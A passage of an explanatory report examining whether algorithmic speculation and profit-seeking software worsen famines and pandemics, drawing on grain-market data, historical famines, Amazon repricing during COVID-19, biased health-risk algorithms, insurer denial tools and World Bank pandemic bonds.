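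Funds then sold for about two months. In *Funds continue to liquidate long positions in grain markets*, Magnuson (2026) attributes much of the fall in maize and soybean prices to this selling. Funds sold nearly 79,000 maize contracts in one week, and by early November they held more short positions than long ones, according to AgUpdate.

But the official forecasts had changed direction too. The USDA cut its estimate of American maize yields in August and September and raised it in October. Funds that bought after the first two reports and sold after the third were following the best public information about the crop. They may still have pushed the price too far in both directions. To measure that, researchers would need to know what maize would have cost with the same reports but fewer funds trading.

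The latest figures show no food price crisis on world markets. The FAO's index of world food prices averaged 132.0 points in November 2026, down 1.3% from October but up 5.4% from a year earlier (FAO, 2026). *World food prices extend monthly fall in November* (2026) puts the index 17.6% below its March 2022 peak. Cereal prices fell 2.8% in the month, although rice prices rose 4.8% on new demand from Asian importers.

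Habertürk's *Küresel gıda fiyatları kasımda üst üste ikinci ay geriledi* reports that the FAO expects world cereal stocks to reach a record 979.9 million tonnes by the end of the season. That isn't good evidence of hoarding, because much of the added grain is wheat stranded in Russia and Ukraine.

Even on a generous estimate, speculation therefore accounts for only part of the height of the September 2026 peak and part of the speed of the fall. None of the reports on these months separates trading by programs from trading by people. Grain trading is almost certainly more automated than it was in 2008, yet prices rose much less in 2026.

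### Do position limits work?

The usual proposal for restraining speculators is a position limit, which caps how many contracts one trader may hold. The United States has had limits on grain since 1938. After the 2008 crisis Congress told the CFTC to extend them to other commodities, but a judge struck down the first attempt in 2012 because the agency hadn't shown the limits were necessary. The CFTC finished a new version in 2020 and also phased out an exemption that had let banks exceed the limits when they bought futures for index investors.

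In the last weeks of a contract, limits have the clear purpose of preventing corners. In a corner, a trader who owns most of the contracts and most of the grain available for delivery can demand almost any price from those who have promised to deliver. The 2020 rule makes this much harder by allowing a speculator to hold only 1,200 Chicago wheat contracts, or about 163,000 tonnes, in those weeks.

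In earlier months the limits are much higher, at 19,300 contracts for Chicago wheat and 57,800 for maize. Nine traders could have held the funds' entire record position in maize in September 2026. In wheat, the funds' combined net position at the time was smaller than the limit for one trader. Limiting each trader's position does little to stop hundreds of traders from buying the same thing in the same week.

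Regulators can add positions together when traders act by agreement. In 1977 the CFTC sued members of the Hunt family of Texas, who had together bought more than 20 million bushels of soybeans when the limit was 3 million each. A court agreed that they had acted together. When trading programs arrive at the same position because their models are alike, there is no agreement, so the limits would apply to each program separately.

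Evidence that limits lower food prices is scarce, partly because governments rarely change them while everything else stays the same. Outright bans provide a cruder test. India stopped futures trading in wheat and rice in early 2007. A year later, a government committee under the economist Abhijit Sen reported that it couldn't establish whether futures had raised prices, because the period was short and much else had changed. The United States has banned onion futures since 1958. Fortune reported that onion prices rose about 400% between October 2006 and April 2007, then lost almost all of that gain within a year. This shows that prices can swing wildly without futures speculation, but onions are a poor guide to wheat because they rot, while merchants can store wheat from one year to the next.

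Stricter limits could also keep out speculators who buy the futures that farmers sell. Farmers would then get a lower price when they hedge, and some might plant less. A limit that rose and fell with the market's total speculative position would address the actual concern more directly, but it would force traders to sell just when everyone else had reached the limit too.

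## When does a rise in food prices become a famine?

If speculation adds a few percent to the price of grain, most families can cover the increase by spending less on other things. Famine begins when many people can't get enough to eat even if they give up everything else. This can happen while silos are full, and usually no one has broken the law.

### What a family can command

The economist Amartya Sen used the word "entitlement" for the food a person can get through their own production, wages, trade or public support. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he argued that people starve when their entitlement collapses, whether or not the total food supply has fallen. Suppose a labourer's family earns 2.00 a day and spends 1.20 of it on grain.

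| | Daily income | Cost of the usual grain | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Grain rises 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Wages fall 20% | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Both | 1.60 | 1.80 | −0.20 |

The family can get through either change alone. If both happen, it can buy only 89% of its usual grain, even if it spends nothing on cooking fuel, medicine or rent. Meanwhile a neighbour with grain to sell earns 50% more per sack.

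The two changes often happen together, because a flood that damages the crop also takes away the work of harvesting it. Hungry labourers then grow weaker and earn less. Herders can end up selling so many animals to buy grain that livestock becomes cheap just as grain becomes expensive.

*Famines and Economics* (Ravallion, 1996) gives a comparison that supports Sen. When famine struck Ethiopia and Sudan in 1983–84, their food output was 11% and 13% lower, respectively, than a few years earlier. Cape Verde and Zimbabwe lost about 40% of their food output in the same period but had no famine.

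Ravallion also argues that the risk of death rises faster than the shortage of food. A person who eats 10% less for two months is more likely to survive than one who eats normally for one month and 20% less for the next. He calculated that steadier grain prices would have reduced deaths in two South Asian famines even if the average price had stayed the same. Trading that only widens price swings could therefore cause deaths, if the swings last for weeks and affect people who are already hungry.

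### The argument over Bengal

Sen's best-known case is Bengal, a province of British India where millions died in the famine of 1943. He found that Bengal had more food per person that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. But the government was spending heavily on the war, and food prices rose fourfold while the wages of rural labourers lagged far behind. If rice costs four times as much and a wage has only doubled, a day's work buys half as much rice. The government also bought rice in the countryside to sell cheaply in Calcutta, where factories were supplying the army. Traders and frightened households held back stocks.

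Critics think Sen underestimated the crop failure. In the *New York Review of Books*, the historian Mark Tauger and Sen argued about brown spot, a fungal disease that attacked the rice in late 1942 (Tauger and Sen, 2011). Tauger pointed out that yields at two research stations often fell to a tenth of the previous year's, and that the weather had favoured the disease all over Bengal. Sen replied that the stations were in two of the province's 27 districts. Tauger also objected that Sen's harvest figures came mostly from forecasts. Sen answered that an official inquiry had later corrected them, but Tauger said it had corrected the figures for area planted and not the forecast yields.

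The size of the harvest is still in dispute. A large crop failure would change the explanation of this famine but would not refute Sen's general account, because losing a crop is one way a family can lose its entitlement.

The role of hoarding is also in doubt. *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (Ó Gráda, 2010) describes an official search for large private stocks that found only 100,000 tons of rice, about 1% of a normal year's output. In a later article, Ó Gráda concludes that neither the search nor price movements support the idea of massive hoarding. He blames the British government for not making up a shortfall that would have been manageable in peacetime. The authorities had also seized or destroyed boats so that Japanese invaders couldn't use them, which made it harder to move rice.

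Blaming speculators also limited food imports. At the end of July 1943, the war cabinet in London decided that hoarding was the problem and that imports wouldn't solve it. It offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley, but only a "token shipment" of up to 50,000 tons of Australian wheat. A government that wrongly blamed trading software for a shortage could also import too little food.

### Traders and the famine of 1974

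The evidence against speculators is much stronger in Bangladesh, where, according to Crow, a famine killed several hundred thousand people in 1974. Floods hit the growing rice crop that summer, and newspapers reported the damage. Ravallion tested how rice prices responded to these reports and found that traders had overreacted, pushing prices higher than the information available at the time justified.

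The price of rice in Bangladesh more than doubled between March and October. The harvest turned out to be less than 5% smaller than the previous one, which had been unusually good. Prices fell almost as sharply as they had risen, over a week or two just before the new rice reached the market in November. Ravallion concluded that the country could have avoided the famine with the rice it had if people had spread its use better over the year.

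Speculation was only part of the cause. The floods had also destroyed farm jobs, and *Professor Amartya Sen and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine* (1999) traces the process back to 1972, when prices began to rise faster than wages.

Researchers were keeping careful records of deaths in one rural area, Matlab. Ravallion compared the deaths with how much rice a day's farm wage could buy. Each 1% fall in that amount was associated with about 0.55% more deaths, so a halving would correspond to about 46% more. Outside the famine months, the link was about half as strong and hard to distinguish from chance. A small price rise that might do little measurable harm in an ordinary year may therefore do a great deal of harm when people are already close to starving.

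Traders don't make every famine worse. *Markets and Famines in Pre-Industrial Europe* (Ó Gráda, 2005) finds that French grain markets responded to one another's prices about as well during the famines of 1693–94 and 1709–10 as in normal years. But this test concerns the movement of grain between towns, so it can't show whether merchants stored too much.

### Better forecasts or a shared mistake?

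Traders in 1974 expected a bad harvest and doubted that the government could make up for it. Satellite images and a good crop model might have corrected the first belief weeks before the harvest, which would probably have made hoarding less attractive. Their doubts about the government were more reasonable. Public grain stocks depended partly on foreign aid, which donors had threatened to cut for reasons of foreign policy, and a crop model could not have predicted whether that aid would arrive.

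Even traders who use all the available information sensibly can drive prices too high. *Speculative Price Bubbles in the Rice Market and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine* (Quddus and Becker, 2000) shows that a market for a storable food can have a bubble driven by expectations. A trader who knows the harvest will be normal may still hold rice for another week if others are likely to keep pushing the price up.

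If every trader used the same model, and it wrongly predicted that flooded fields would not recover, they might all hold back rice at once. But newspapers already gave traders a shared source of error in 1974. In a survey outside the famine, every Bangladeshi rice trader sampled tended to overestimate price changes. Software would make this worse only if its mistakes were more alike than those of people reading the same news, or took longer to correct.

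Publishing a forecast of a food shortage can also do harm if nobody has a plan to fill it. In February 1943, Bengal's agriculture minister announced that the province had produced 6.9 million tons of rice and needed 9.3 million. The price of rice rose significantly.

### How far a world price travels

In 1974 the price rise came from inside the country. A price rise on the Chicago exchange first has to reach local markets, and much of it gets lost on the way. Torero (2011), in *Combating Hunger in a World of High and Volatile Food Prices*, summarises studies from three regions:

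- In Latin America, about 20% of a change in the world price of wheat reached the price of bread.
- In Asia, world rice prices affected local prices in all three countries studied, and world wheat prices did in two of them.
- In sub-Saharan Africa, only 13 of 62 local price series showed any link with world prices over four to seven years.

At the Latin American rate, if trading software raised the price of wheat by 5%, bread would cost about 1% more. The African result partly reflects the importance of maize, which countries there trade relatively little. But during the 2007–08 crisis, food prices rose in almost all the African countries studied, so Africa isn't safe from world price rises.

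Distance explains part of the difference. Suppose grain costs $250 a tonne at a port, and trucking it to a landlocked country costs $150, so imported grain sells for $400. After a good harvest, local grain costs $300 and nobody imports any. If the port price then rises by 20%, or $50, the local price doesn't change. After a bad harvest, the country needs imports and the local price rises to $400. The same $50 increase at the port now raises the local price by 12.5%. It would rise just as much if more expensive diesel pushed up trucking costs by a third.

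In a besieged town, food prices depend mainly on how much food gets past the fighters. The National's *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East* (2026) describes siege-like conditions in the Sudanese city of El Obeid. Across Sudan, the price of sorghum more than doubled in the year to August 2026, mainly because of the war and expensive fuel. World food prices rose by only about 5% in the year to November.

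World prices can still affect such places through aid budgets. In June 2026, the United States pledged $800 million to the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, which said the money would help more than 38 million people, according to Action News Jax (2026). That is about $21 each. If half of the money pays for food at world prices, a 10% price rise raises the cost of helping each person by 5%, and the same pledge reaches about 1.8 million fewer people.

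### What causes famines now

Since 2011 the IPC has confirmed famines in Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Gaza. Armed conflict and obstacles to aid contributed to all of them. In Gaza, Israel blocked food deliveries in early 2025 and then restricted them, and it rejected the IPC's August finding of famine. World food prices could most plausibly have contributed in Somalia in 2011, when they peaked during a severe drought. Even there, the armed group al-Shabaab had banned many aid agencies from the areas it controlled.

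The 2026 lists name places at risk of famine. The table combines a WFP summary with later updates.

| Place | Risk of famine identified for 2026 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 14 areas of Darfur and South Kordofan until September | Risk continues in 13 areas until January 2027 |
| South Sudan | Four counties in a worst case, until July | Still among the five countries or regions of highest concern |
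| Somalia | One district in the Bay region in a worst case | Risk receding in Baidoa in November |
| Gaza | The whole territory until mid-April | Alert level lowered, but two thirds of people still in crisis or worse |

The update on Baidoa comes from IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026). The lack of a new confirmation in Sudan doesn't rule out further famine there. UN News' *Sudan* reports that a survey of two camps in South Darfur found acute malnutrition in 38% and 30.8% of children, above the famine threshold, but the IPC's experts didn't have enough survey data for a full analysis. Airstrikes, looting or fighting had hit markets in the Kordofan region more than 170 times in 2026, and a lower price in Chicago does little for people who can't safely walk to a market.

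Conflict was driving hunger in 12 of the 16 places where the UN expected hunger to worsen from December 2026, according to *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026). Yemen is in conflict and also depends heavily on imported food. *UN Warns Hunger Will Deepen in the Middle East* (Fahmy, 2026) reports that Taiz is under near-siege and that attacks on Red Sea ships threaten the country's imports. World prices matter more in Yemen than in El Obeid, so speculation could do more harm, but the attacks on shipping and the near-siege of Taiz are more immediate dangers.

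### Hunger without famine

Many more people go hungry than live in famine. In June 2026, an estimated 266 million people faced high levels of acute food insecurity, according to Down To Earth's *Hunger set to worsen in 13 global hotspots* (2026). Such totals usually include everyone in Phase 3 ("crisis") or above on the IPC scale, where Phase 5 is famine. In Phase 3, families either lack food or have to sell essential belongings to eat. In government-controlled parts of Yemen, 5.4 million people were in Phase 3 or worse late in the year, including 1.8 million in Phase 4 ("emergency").

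The UN agencies estimate that El Niño could push another 49 million people into acute food insecurity by the end of 2027. This estimate doesn't include the effect of the fertiliser and energy shock from the war with Iran. Warnings about that shock have mostly concerned prices and harvests. In June, Torero, by then the FAO's chief economist, told Erkul and Seker (2026) that the price of urea had risen 55% and oil 50%, but wheat only 8% and maize 9%. Stocks from the previous harvest were holding grain prices down, and he expected the shock's effect to grow.

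Supplies had barely recovered by autumn. EnterpriseAM reports that only eight ships carrying urea left the Gulf in September, and that four of Bangladesh's five urea plants had been shut since March for lack of gas. The S&P Global Institute warned that fertiliser shortages, expensive diesel and El Niño could together cause a food crisis. If harvests shrink in 2027, hunger could spread far beyond the war zones, and speculators would be trading in a market with much less spare grain. Whether this led to famine would depend on how governments and aid agencies responded.

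### Cash, public works and reserves

The labourer's family in the example needs another 0.20 a day to buy its usual grain, and 1.00 a day to afford everything it bought before. Giving the family money often works better than giving it food, if traders can bring grain in more cheaply than an aid agency can. Money also lets people stay at home instead of moving to crowded camps, where disease spreads. But in a town that no truck can enter, extra money mostly raises the price of the food already there.

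Governments can also offer work at a low wage to anyone who wants it, which attracts mainly people in need. These schemes have to start early, because starving people may be too weak for manual work. India has combined them with local officials who report signs of famine and newspapers that watch the officials. Ravallion credits this system with helping India avoid famine through many droughts since independence, though it has done much less to end chronic hunger.

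Public grain reserves work partly by changing what traders expect. If traders believe that the government can sell or import enough rice, they have a reason to sell their own before the price falls. If the reserve looks too small, they may hold on to their rice and wait for the reserve to run out. Trading software could detect a small reserve sooner than people do, so governments would need larger stocks or a credible promise of imports. Police raids on hoarders, which Bangladesh tried in 1974, are less useful. Ravallion suspects that they improve a government's image more than they help to feed people.

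Crow found that events in Bangladesh in 1984 seemed to follow a similar course to those of 1974, but the country avoided famine. Ravallion includes 1984 among the cases where a fast public response almost certainly prevented disaster.

Aid can fill the gap when a government can't or won't act, but food and nutrition aid to the five countries or regions of highest concern fell by about 62% between 2022 and 2025, and aid to Yemen fell by 79%. By comparison, if a speculator adds 5% to the price of grain, a fixed food budget buys about 5% less.

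### Warnings that release money

Warnings save lives only if someone acts on them. People in Ethiopia had been eating wild plants, leaving home and selling livestock for at least a year before most outside help arrived for the 1984 famine. Some aid agencies therefore agree in advance to pay when a forecast crosses a set threshold.

In July 2020, a forecast of severe flooding in Bangladesh led the WFP to send about $53 each to more than 23,000 families, most of them before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and her co-authors found that these families were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar families who hadn't received the money. The forecast came from a conventional flood model, so the result supports sending money early but provides little evidence about AI.

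So far, most evidence that AI can forecast famines comes from tests on past data. In 2023 Ananth Balashankar, Lakshminarayanan Subramanian and Samuel Fraiberger trained a model on more than 11 million news articles. Adding signals from the news improved predictions of food crises in 21 countries up to a year ahead. The study couldn't test whether better predictions would have brought help sooner.

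Such models also need survey data, both to train them and to check their predictions. An FAO official told Schoenthaler that the aid cuts were making it harder to collect data on hunger. Automatic payments can be tied to a river level, which nobody can change to trigger one. They are harder to use in a war, because an army can close a road the day after the forecast, and money sent to families on the other side won't bring them any food.

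## Could profit-seeking algorithms make a pandemic worse?

A pandemic can make masks, medicines and hospital beds scarce within weeks, much as a failed harvest makes grain scarce. A nurse who can't get a mask may also infect patients who had no part in the purchase, so the mask's price leaves out much of its value. When people went looking for masks in early 2020, software was already setting many of the prices.

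### Programs that follow each other up

Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon, and Amazon's algorithm picks one of them for the "Buy Box", the default choice on the page. The Markup's *Why Am I Paying $60 for That Bag of Rice on Amazon.com?* (2020) cites estimates that 80% of shoppers buy through the box. Many sellers use repricing software to win it at the highest price they can. Zentail, which sells such software, said in 2020 that its program adjusts prices every minute within a range set by the merchant. As stock dwindles, programs like this raise the price until they lose the box.

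A well-stocked seller with a steady price normally keeps other sellers' prices down. Once that seller runs out, the remaining pricing programs may have only each other's prices to react to. Suppose two sellers of hand sanitiser are left, both charging $10. The first seller's program always charges 1% less than the second. The second seller has better reviews, so its program always charges 10% more than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089, so after nine rounds the second seller charges more than $21 a bottle, even if nobody has bought one. Two programs once raised the price of a science textbook to $24 million by reacting to each other's prices.

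A maximum price in each program prevents such absurd results, but both programs may then settle at the maximum. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who had studied pricing on Amazon, told The Markup that a $20 bottle of sanitiser might reflect either a real shortage or programs that had all reached their maximum prices. Seller Snap, which also sells repricing software, warned merchants in *Coronavirus repricing and price gouging on Amazon* that a program built to maximise profit would raise prices along with unethical competitors.

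The price rises were large. A bag of rice that usually cost about $10 reached $59.99 on 21 March 2020, then fell to about $20 a month later. *Seller reputation and price gouging* (Cabral and Xu, 2021) provides the most careful evidence on masks. From mid-January to March 2020, independent sellers on Amazon charged 2.4 times Amazon's 2019 price for 3M masks. When Amazon had run out, sellers who were new to the product raised their prices by 178%, while established sellers raised theirs by 56.7%. Sanitiser showed a similar pattern.

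Cabral and Xu attribute the difference to reputation, since established sellers had more to lose. They had no data on who used repricing software, so their study can't show how much of the price rise the software caused. But professional merchants are the most likely to use such software, so if it had been the main cause, established sellers would probably have raised prices at least as much as newcomers.

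People also raised prices without software. In *Impact of COVID-19 on the supply chain of essential health commodities*, a study in Dar es Salaam, participants said that some suppliers held back goods used against COVID-19 to push up the price.

Software also removed sellers from the market. Amazon's *Price gouging has no place in our stores* reports that the company took down more than half a million offers, partly with automated systems that looked for unfair prices. Fortune (2020) reports that one merchant withdrew about 100 products, including sanitiser and toilet paper, after receiving warnings. Merchants complained that they had received automated warnings even though they had not raised their prices. If the merchants were right, a program meant to protect customers also left customers with less to buy.

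### Do higher prices bring out more masks?

Many economists would let prices rise in a shortage. If a shop has 1,000 bottles of sanitiser at $3 and the first 100 customers take ten each, nobody else gets any. At $9, the same customers might take two each and leave 800 for others. Chicago Booth Review's *How Retailers Inadvertently Contribute to Hoarding* (2020) describes research suggesting that large retailers made hoarding worse by raising prices too slowly, because they feared accusations of profiteering.

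A higher price can also increase supply. A factory may add a night shift, or a dentist with spare masks may sell them to a hospital. But someone who empties a pharmacy's shelves and resells the stock online adds nothing to the supply. Factories plan production lines around months of expected sales, so a short-lived price spike gives them little reason to invest. 3M doubled its mask production in early 2020 without raising its own prices, partly by using spare capacity it had kept for emergencies.

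Price is also a poor guide to who needs a mask most. An office worker who can stay at home may be able to pay $20 for one, while a hospital cleaner who meets dozens of vulnerable people can't. If the office worker gets the mask, more people may fall ill. A repricing program has no information about that risk, and neither does a human seller who takes the highest offer.

### Who got vaccinated first

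Governments bought nearly all COVID-19 vaccines, and rich countries signed contracts before regulators had approved any of them. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) used a model of the disease to estimate how many deaths the vaccines prevented up to 8 December 2021.

| Countries | Fully vaccinated | Deaths prevented per 10,000 people | Deaths prevented per 10,000 doses |
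|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 68.8% | 66 | 46 |
| Upper-middle income | 50.1% | 37 | 34 |
| Lower-middle income | 29.8% | 22 | 30 |
| Low income | 3.6% | 3 | 26 |

In total, vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths, but only about 180,000 of these were in low-income countries. COVAX, the international programme for sharing vaccines, had aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in the countries it supported. If every low-income country had reached 20%, vaccines would have prevented about 80,000 additional deaths there, an increase of 45%. At the World Health Organization's target of 40%, they would have prevented about 200,000 more, an increase of 111%.

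*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* gives a larger estimate because it models vaccination at the speed of rich countries. In its model of 20 poorer countries, this would have prevented more than half of the deaths. Delivering the same number of doses earlier would have prevented between 6% and 50% of them, depending on the country.

The last column of the table compares average doses, which is the wrong comparison. By that measure, doses seem to have done more good in rich countries, probably because their populations are older and COVID-19 kills mainly older people. But a dose for a healthy 25-year-old in Europe probably prevented far fewer deaths than one for a 70-year-old in Africa would have. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* supports this. In its model of 152 countries, more sharing greatly reduced deaths in poorer countries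 and increased them only slightly in some donor countries, as long as vulnerable people everywhere got their doses in time.

All these figures depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved. Watson and colleagues, for example, assumed that governments would not have imposed stricter lockdowns if there had been no vaccines, so their estimate of lives saved is probably too high.

Algorithms had little to do with the unequal supply of vaccines. Watson and colleagues attribute COVAX's shortage to countries that secured more than their share, companies that didn't deliver what they had promised, and doses that arrived close to their expiry dates. Profit played a part, because companies had reason to prioritize customers who paid early and well, but people, not algorithms, negotiated the contracts.

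In December 2020, Stanford's hospital used a formula to decide which employees to vaccinate first. It gave points for age and place of work, but the doctors in training were young and had no fixed workplace because they moved between departments. Many of them were treating COVID-19 patients, yet only seven of more than 1,300 were among the first 5,000 people chosen. The formula's designers had left out the most important factor, contact with infected people. The formula did not use machine learning or seek profit.

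### When cost stands in for illness

A program that does pursue money, or that uses money to measure something else, can make a similar mistake on a much larger scale. American health systems use software to find patients who need extra help, such as regular calls from a nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one such program, typical of software that affected millions of people. The program scored each patient's risk by predicting how much their care would cost.

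Cost is an imperfect substitute, or proxy, for illness. Sick people usually need more care, but some can't easily get it. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly, and that care costs $9,000 a year. The other can't take time off work or lives far from a clinic, and gets care that costs $6,000. Even if the program predicts both costs correctly, it may give the second person a lower score.

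Black patients were more often in the second person's position. At the same risk score, they were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program could produce the disparity without any data on race. When the researchers worked with its developer on a version that also predicted health, the bias fell by 84%.

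It is less clear whether the original target was a mistake from the owner's point of view. An insurer that wants to save money has good reason to look for the patients who will cost most. It has much less reason than a doctor to care about patients who are ill but cost little.

### Insurers and denied care

A dispute over older Americans' care also centres on saving money. Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member of a scheme called Medicare Advantage. The insurer usually keeps more money if it pays for less care. For many treatments, it requires prior authorisation, meaning it must agree to pay before the treatment begins.

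The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth. The program compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Two families sued in 2023, claiming that the insurer used these predictions to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. A spokesperson told CBS News that the tool is only a guide and doesn't decide coverage. But naviHealth's internal documents set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

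Testimony to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025) cites a US Senate report that UnitedHealth refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was introducing more automation. The timing suggests that the software may have caused the increase, but the company could also have decided to refuse more requests and used the software to do it.

The lawsuit's most repeated claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that the insurer reversed, not the share of all its decisions that were wrong. The US health department's inspector general gives better figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. In June 2024, the 19 organisations it reviewed refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients or their doctors appealed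 18% of those refusals and won 95% of the appeals.

This means that out of 1,000 requests, insurers refused about 120, people appealed about 22 of those refusals, and insurers reversed about 21. If the insurers were right about everyone who didn't appeal, about 17% of the refusals were wrong. If the other refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 95% were wrong. The true share is probably between these figures, although an appeal can also succeed because a doctor sends in missing documents.

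NaviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that made their own decisions and 9% for other contractors. It lost 97% of appeals, but appeals succeeded almost as often overall. The inspector general's figures therefore don't show that the software is the main problem, and they don't adjust for differences between patients.

The courts haven't settled the matter. In February 2025, a judge let the families pursue their claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, and in March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over information on how it built nH Predict. Cigna, another insurer, faces a separate lawsuit over a tool that allegedly let its doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that patients in that case asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a group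 of three million people.

In January 2026, Medicare started a trial called WISeR, in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments in the public programme and receive a percentage of the savings. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Medicare's administrators argue that the companies have no reason to refuse valid requests, because they can lose payments or their place in the trial if they do. This holds only if the administrators catch bad refusals, since refusing a treatment usually saves more than approving it.

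Early complaints concern delays. In the *WISeR Snapshot Report*, Senator Cantwell's office reported that answers at one hospital system, the University of Washington's, took 15–20 days on average instead of one to three. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* expected a modest effect in the first year because relatively few patients use the treatments involved.

### Why a bad proxy is worse in an epidemic

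An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a broken ankle harms the patient and the family, but one that wrongly refuses a test to someone with an infectious disease can also harm strangers. Suppose each infected person infects 1.2 others on average. One missed case then leads to about 31 further infections over ten rounds of transmission, so preventing that case would have been worth far more than the cost of treating one patient.

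Relationships that held in older data can also stop holding during a pandemic. In the spring of 2020, many sick people avoided hospitals for fear of infection. Their medical costs fell while their health got worse, so a program that judged health by recent spending would have scored them as healthier.

The number of confirmed cases is another risky proxy. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 infected people. The first has enough tests to find half of them, and the second has only enough to find a tenth. A program that divides 600 new test kits in proportion to confirmed cases sends 500 to the first district and 100 to the second. The first then finds even more of its cases and gets a larger share next time.

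American relief payments in 2020 show a similar problem without AI. Much of the money for hospitals depended on their past revenue, which reflects their prices and their patients' insurance as well as how many sick people they treat. Counties with the largest share of Black residents received $506 per person, compared with $380 in other counties. But Kakani, Chandra and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of COVID-19 Relief Funding to Disproportionately Black Counties*, found that among counties with the same funding, those with the largest share of Black residents had more COVID-19 and hospitals in worse financial condition. Congress needed to send money quickly and already had revenue figures. Designers of an automated system would also be tempted to use whatever data they could get fastest.

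### The bonds that paid late

After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank set up a fund meant to pay poor countries automatically during an outbreak. In 2017 it sold "pandemic bonds" to investors, who earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The riskier bonds paid a premium of 11.5%, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020).

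For a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass after the start of the outbreak. It had to kill at least 250 people in developing countries, including 20 or more in each of at least two of them, and the number of cases there had to be growing exponentially. An outside company checked the figures. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the dates:

| 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Start of the two weeks that first met the growth condition |
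| 16 April | The outside company's report on those two weeks |
| 27 April | The fund divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | All the money has reached them |

Even the decision to pay came almost three months after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. If cases double every week, a four-week delay means sixteen times as many infections.

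The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the bonds paid out. But ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* reports that many of them were short of tests, so they probably had more cases than they reported and found it harder to prove that they qualified. The deal wasn't bad as insurance, since poor countries received almost twice the $107.2 million that donors paid in premiums, but it failed at its main purpose, which was to provide money quickly.

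The fund also had a cash reserve controlled by a committee. It sent a total of $61.4 million during two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the money moved within days of each approval. The committee, using its own judgement, was quicker than the formula. But investors would be unlikely to accept this arrangement for their bonds, because a committee that wanted to help would always have a reason to take their money.

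GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* argues against giving up on pandemic bonds, since similar bonds have worked for earthquakes in Peru and Mexico. But instruments can measure an earthquake within minutes, whereas health workers have to find and test the victims of an epidemic. AI might estimate the size of an outbreak sooner from incomplete data, but this would work only if investors trusted the estimate and governments couldn't manipulate it.

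### Why firms prepare too little

Unlike a seller of masks, a vaccine company has to spend money years before anyone knows whether there will be a shortage. Suppose it could prepare a vaccine against a dangerous family of viruses for $300 million, and would earn $2 billion if such a virus spread. If the chance of that is 10%, its expected earnings are $200 million, which is less than the vaccine would cost. A company that looks only at profit won't prepare, even if the vaccine would prevent $1 trillion of damage.

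The company can't collect most of that benefit. A vaccinated person also protects people who never bought a dose, and shops and schools that reopen because of the vaccine don't pay the company for it. In a crisis, governments may also force the price down. Juan Camilo Castillo and his co-authors estimated in 2021 that the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth about $5,800 per course to the world. The companies charged $6–40 per course.

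Work on bird flu vaccines shows how much pandemic preparation depends on public money. In May 2025 the US government cancelled awards of about $766 million to Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines. Moderna looked for other funding rather than paying for everything itself, and in December an international foundation, CEPI, promised up to $54.3 million for a final-stage trial.

Safety checks have the same weakness. Companies that make DNA for laboratories can check orders and customers to avoid supplying someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Like the grain traders in the earlier example, a company can win business by skipping these checks, while the victims of an outbreak could be anywhere.

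Many of the largest companies still check their orders voluntarily. The main funders of research can help them by adopting a rule that allows purchases only from companies that check, so that companies that skip the checks lose customers. The American government adopted such a rule in 2024 for research it funds, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for a revision. Software could also help by making the checks cheaper and faster, so that a dishonest competitor would gain less by skipping them.

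### Profit, AI and faster medicines

Profit also helped to end the worst of the pandemic. Private companies developed and made most of the vaccines, which are estimated to have saved 19.8 million lives in their first year, or about 54,000 a day. A technology that brought the next vaccine forward by even a few weeks could therefore save more lives than are ever likely to be lost because of high mask prices.

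AI has begun to produce medicines that work in trials. In 2025, Insilico Medicine published results for rentosertib, a drug for a deadly lung disease. AI helped find both the drug and the protein it acts on. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in those on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. Also in 2025, researchers at MIT used AI to design two antibiotics that worked against drug-resistant bacteria in mice. The lung trial was small and the antibiotics haven't been tested in humans, so neither result shows how much AI would help in a pandemic.

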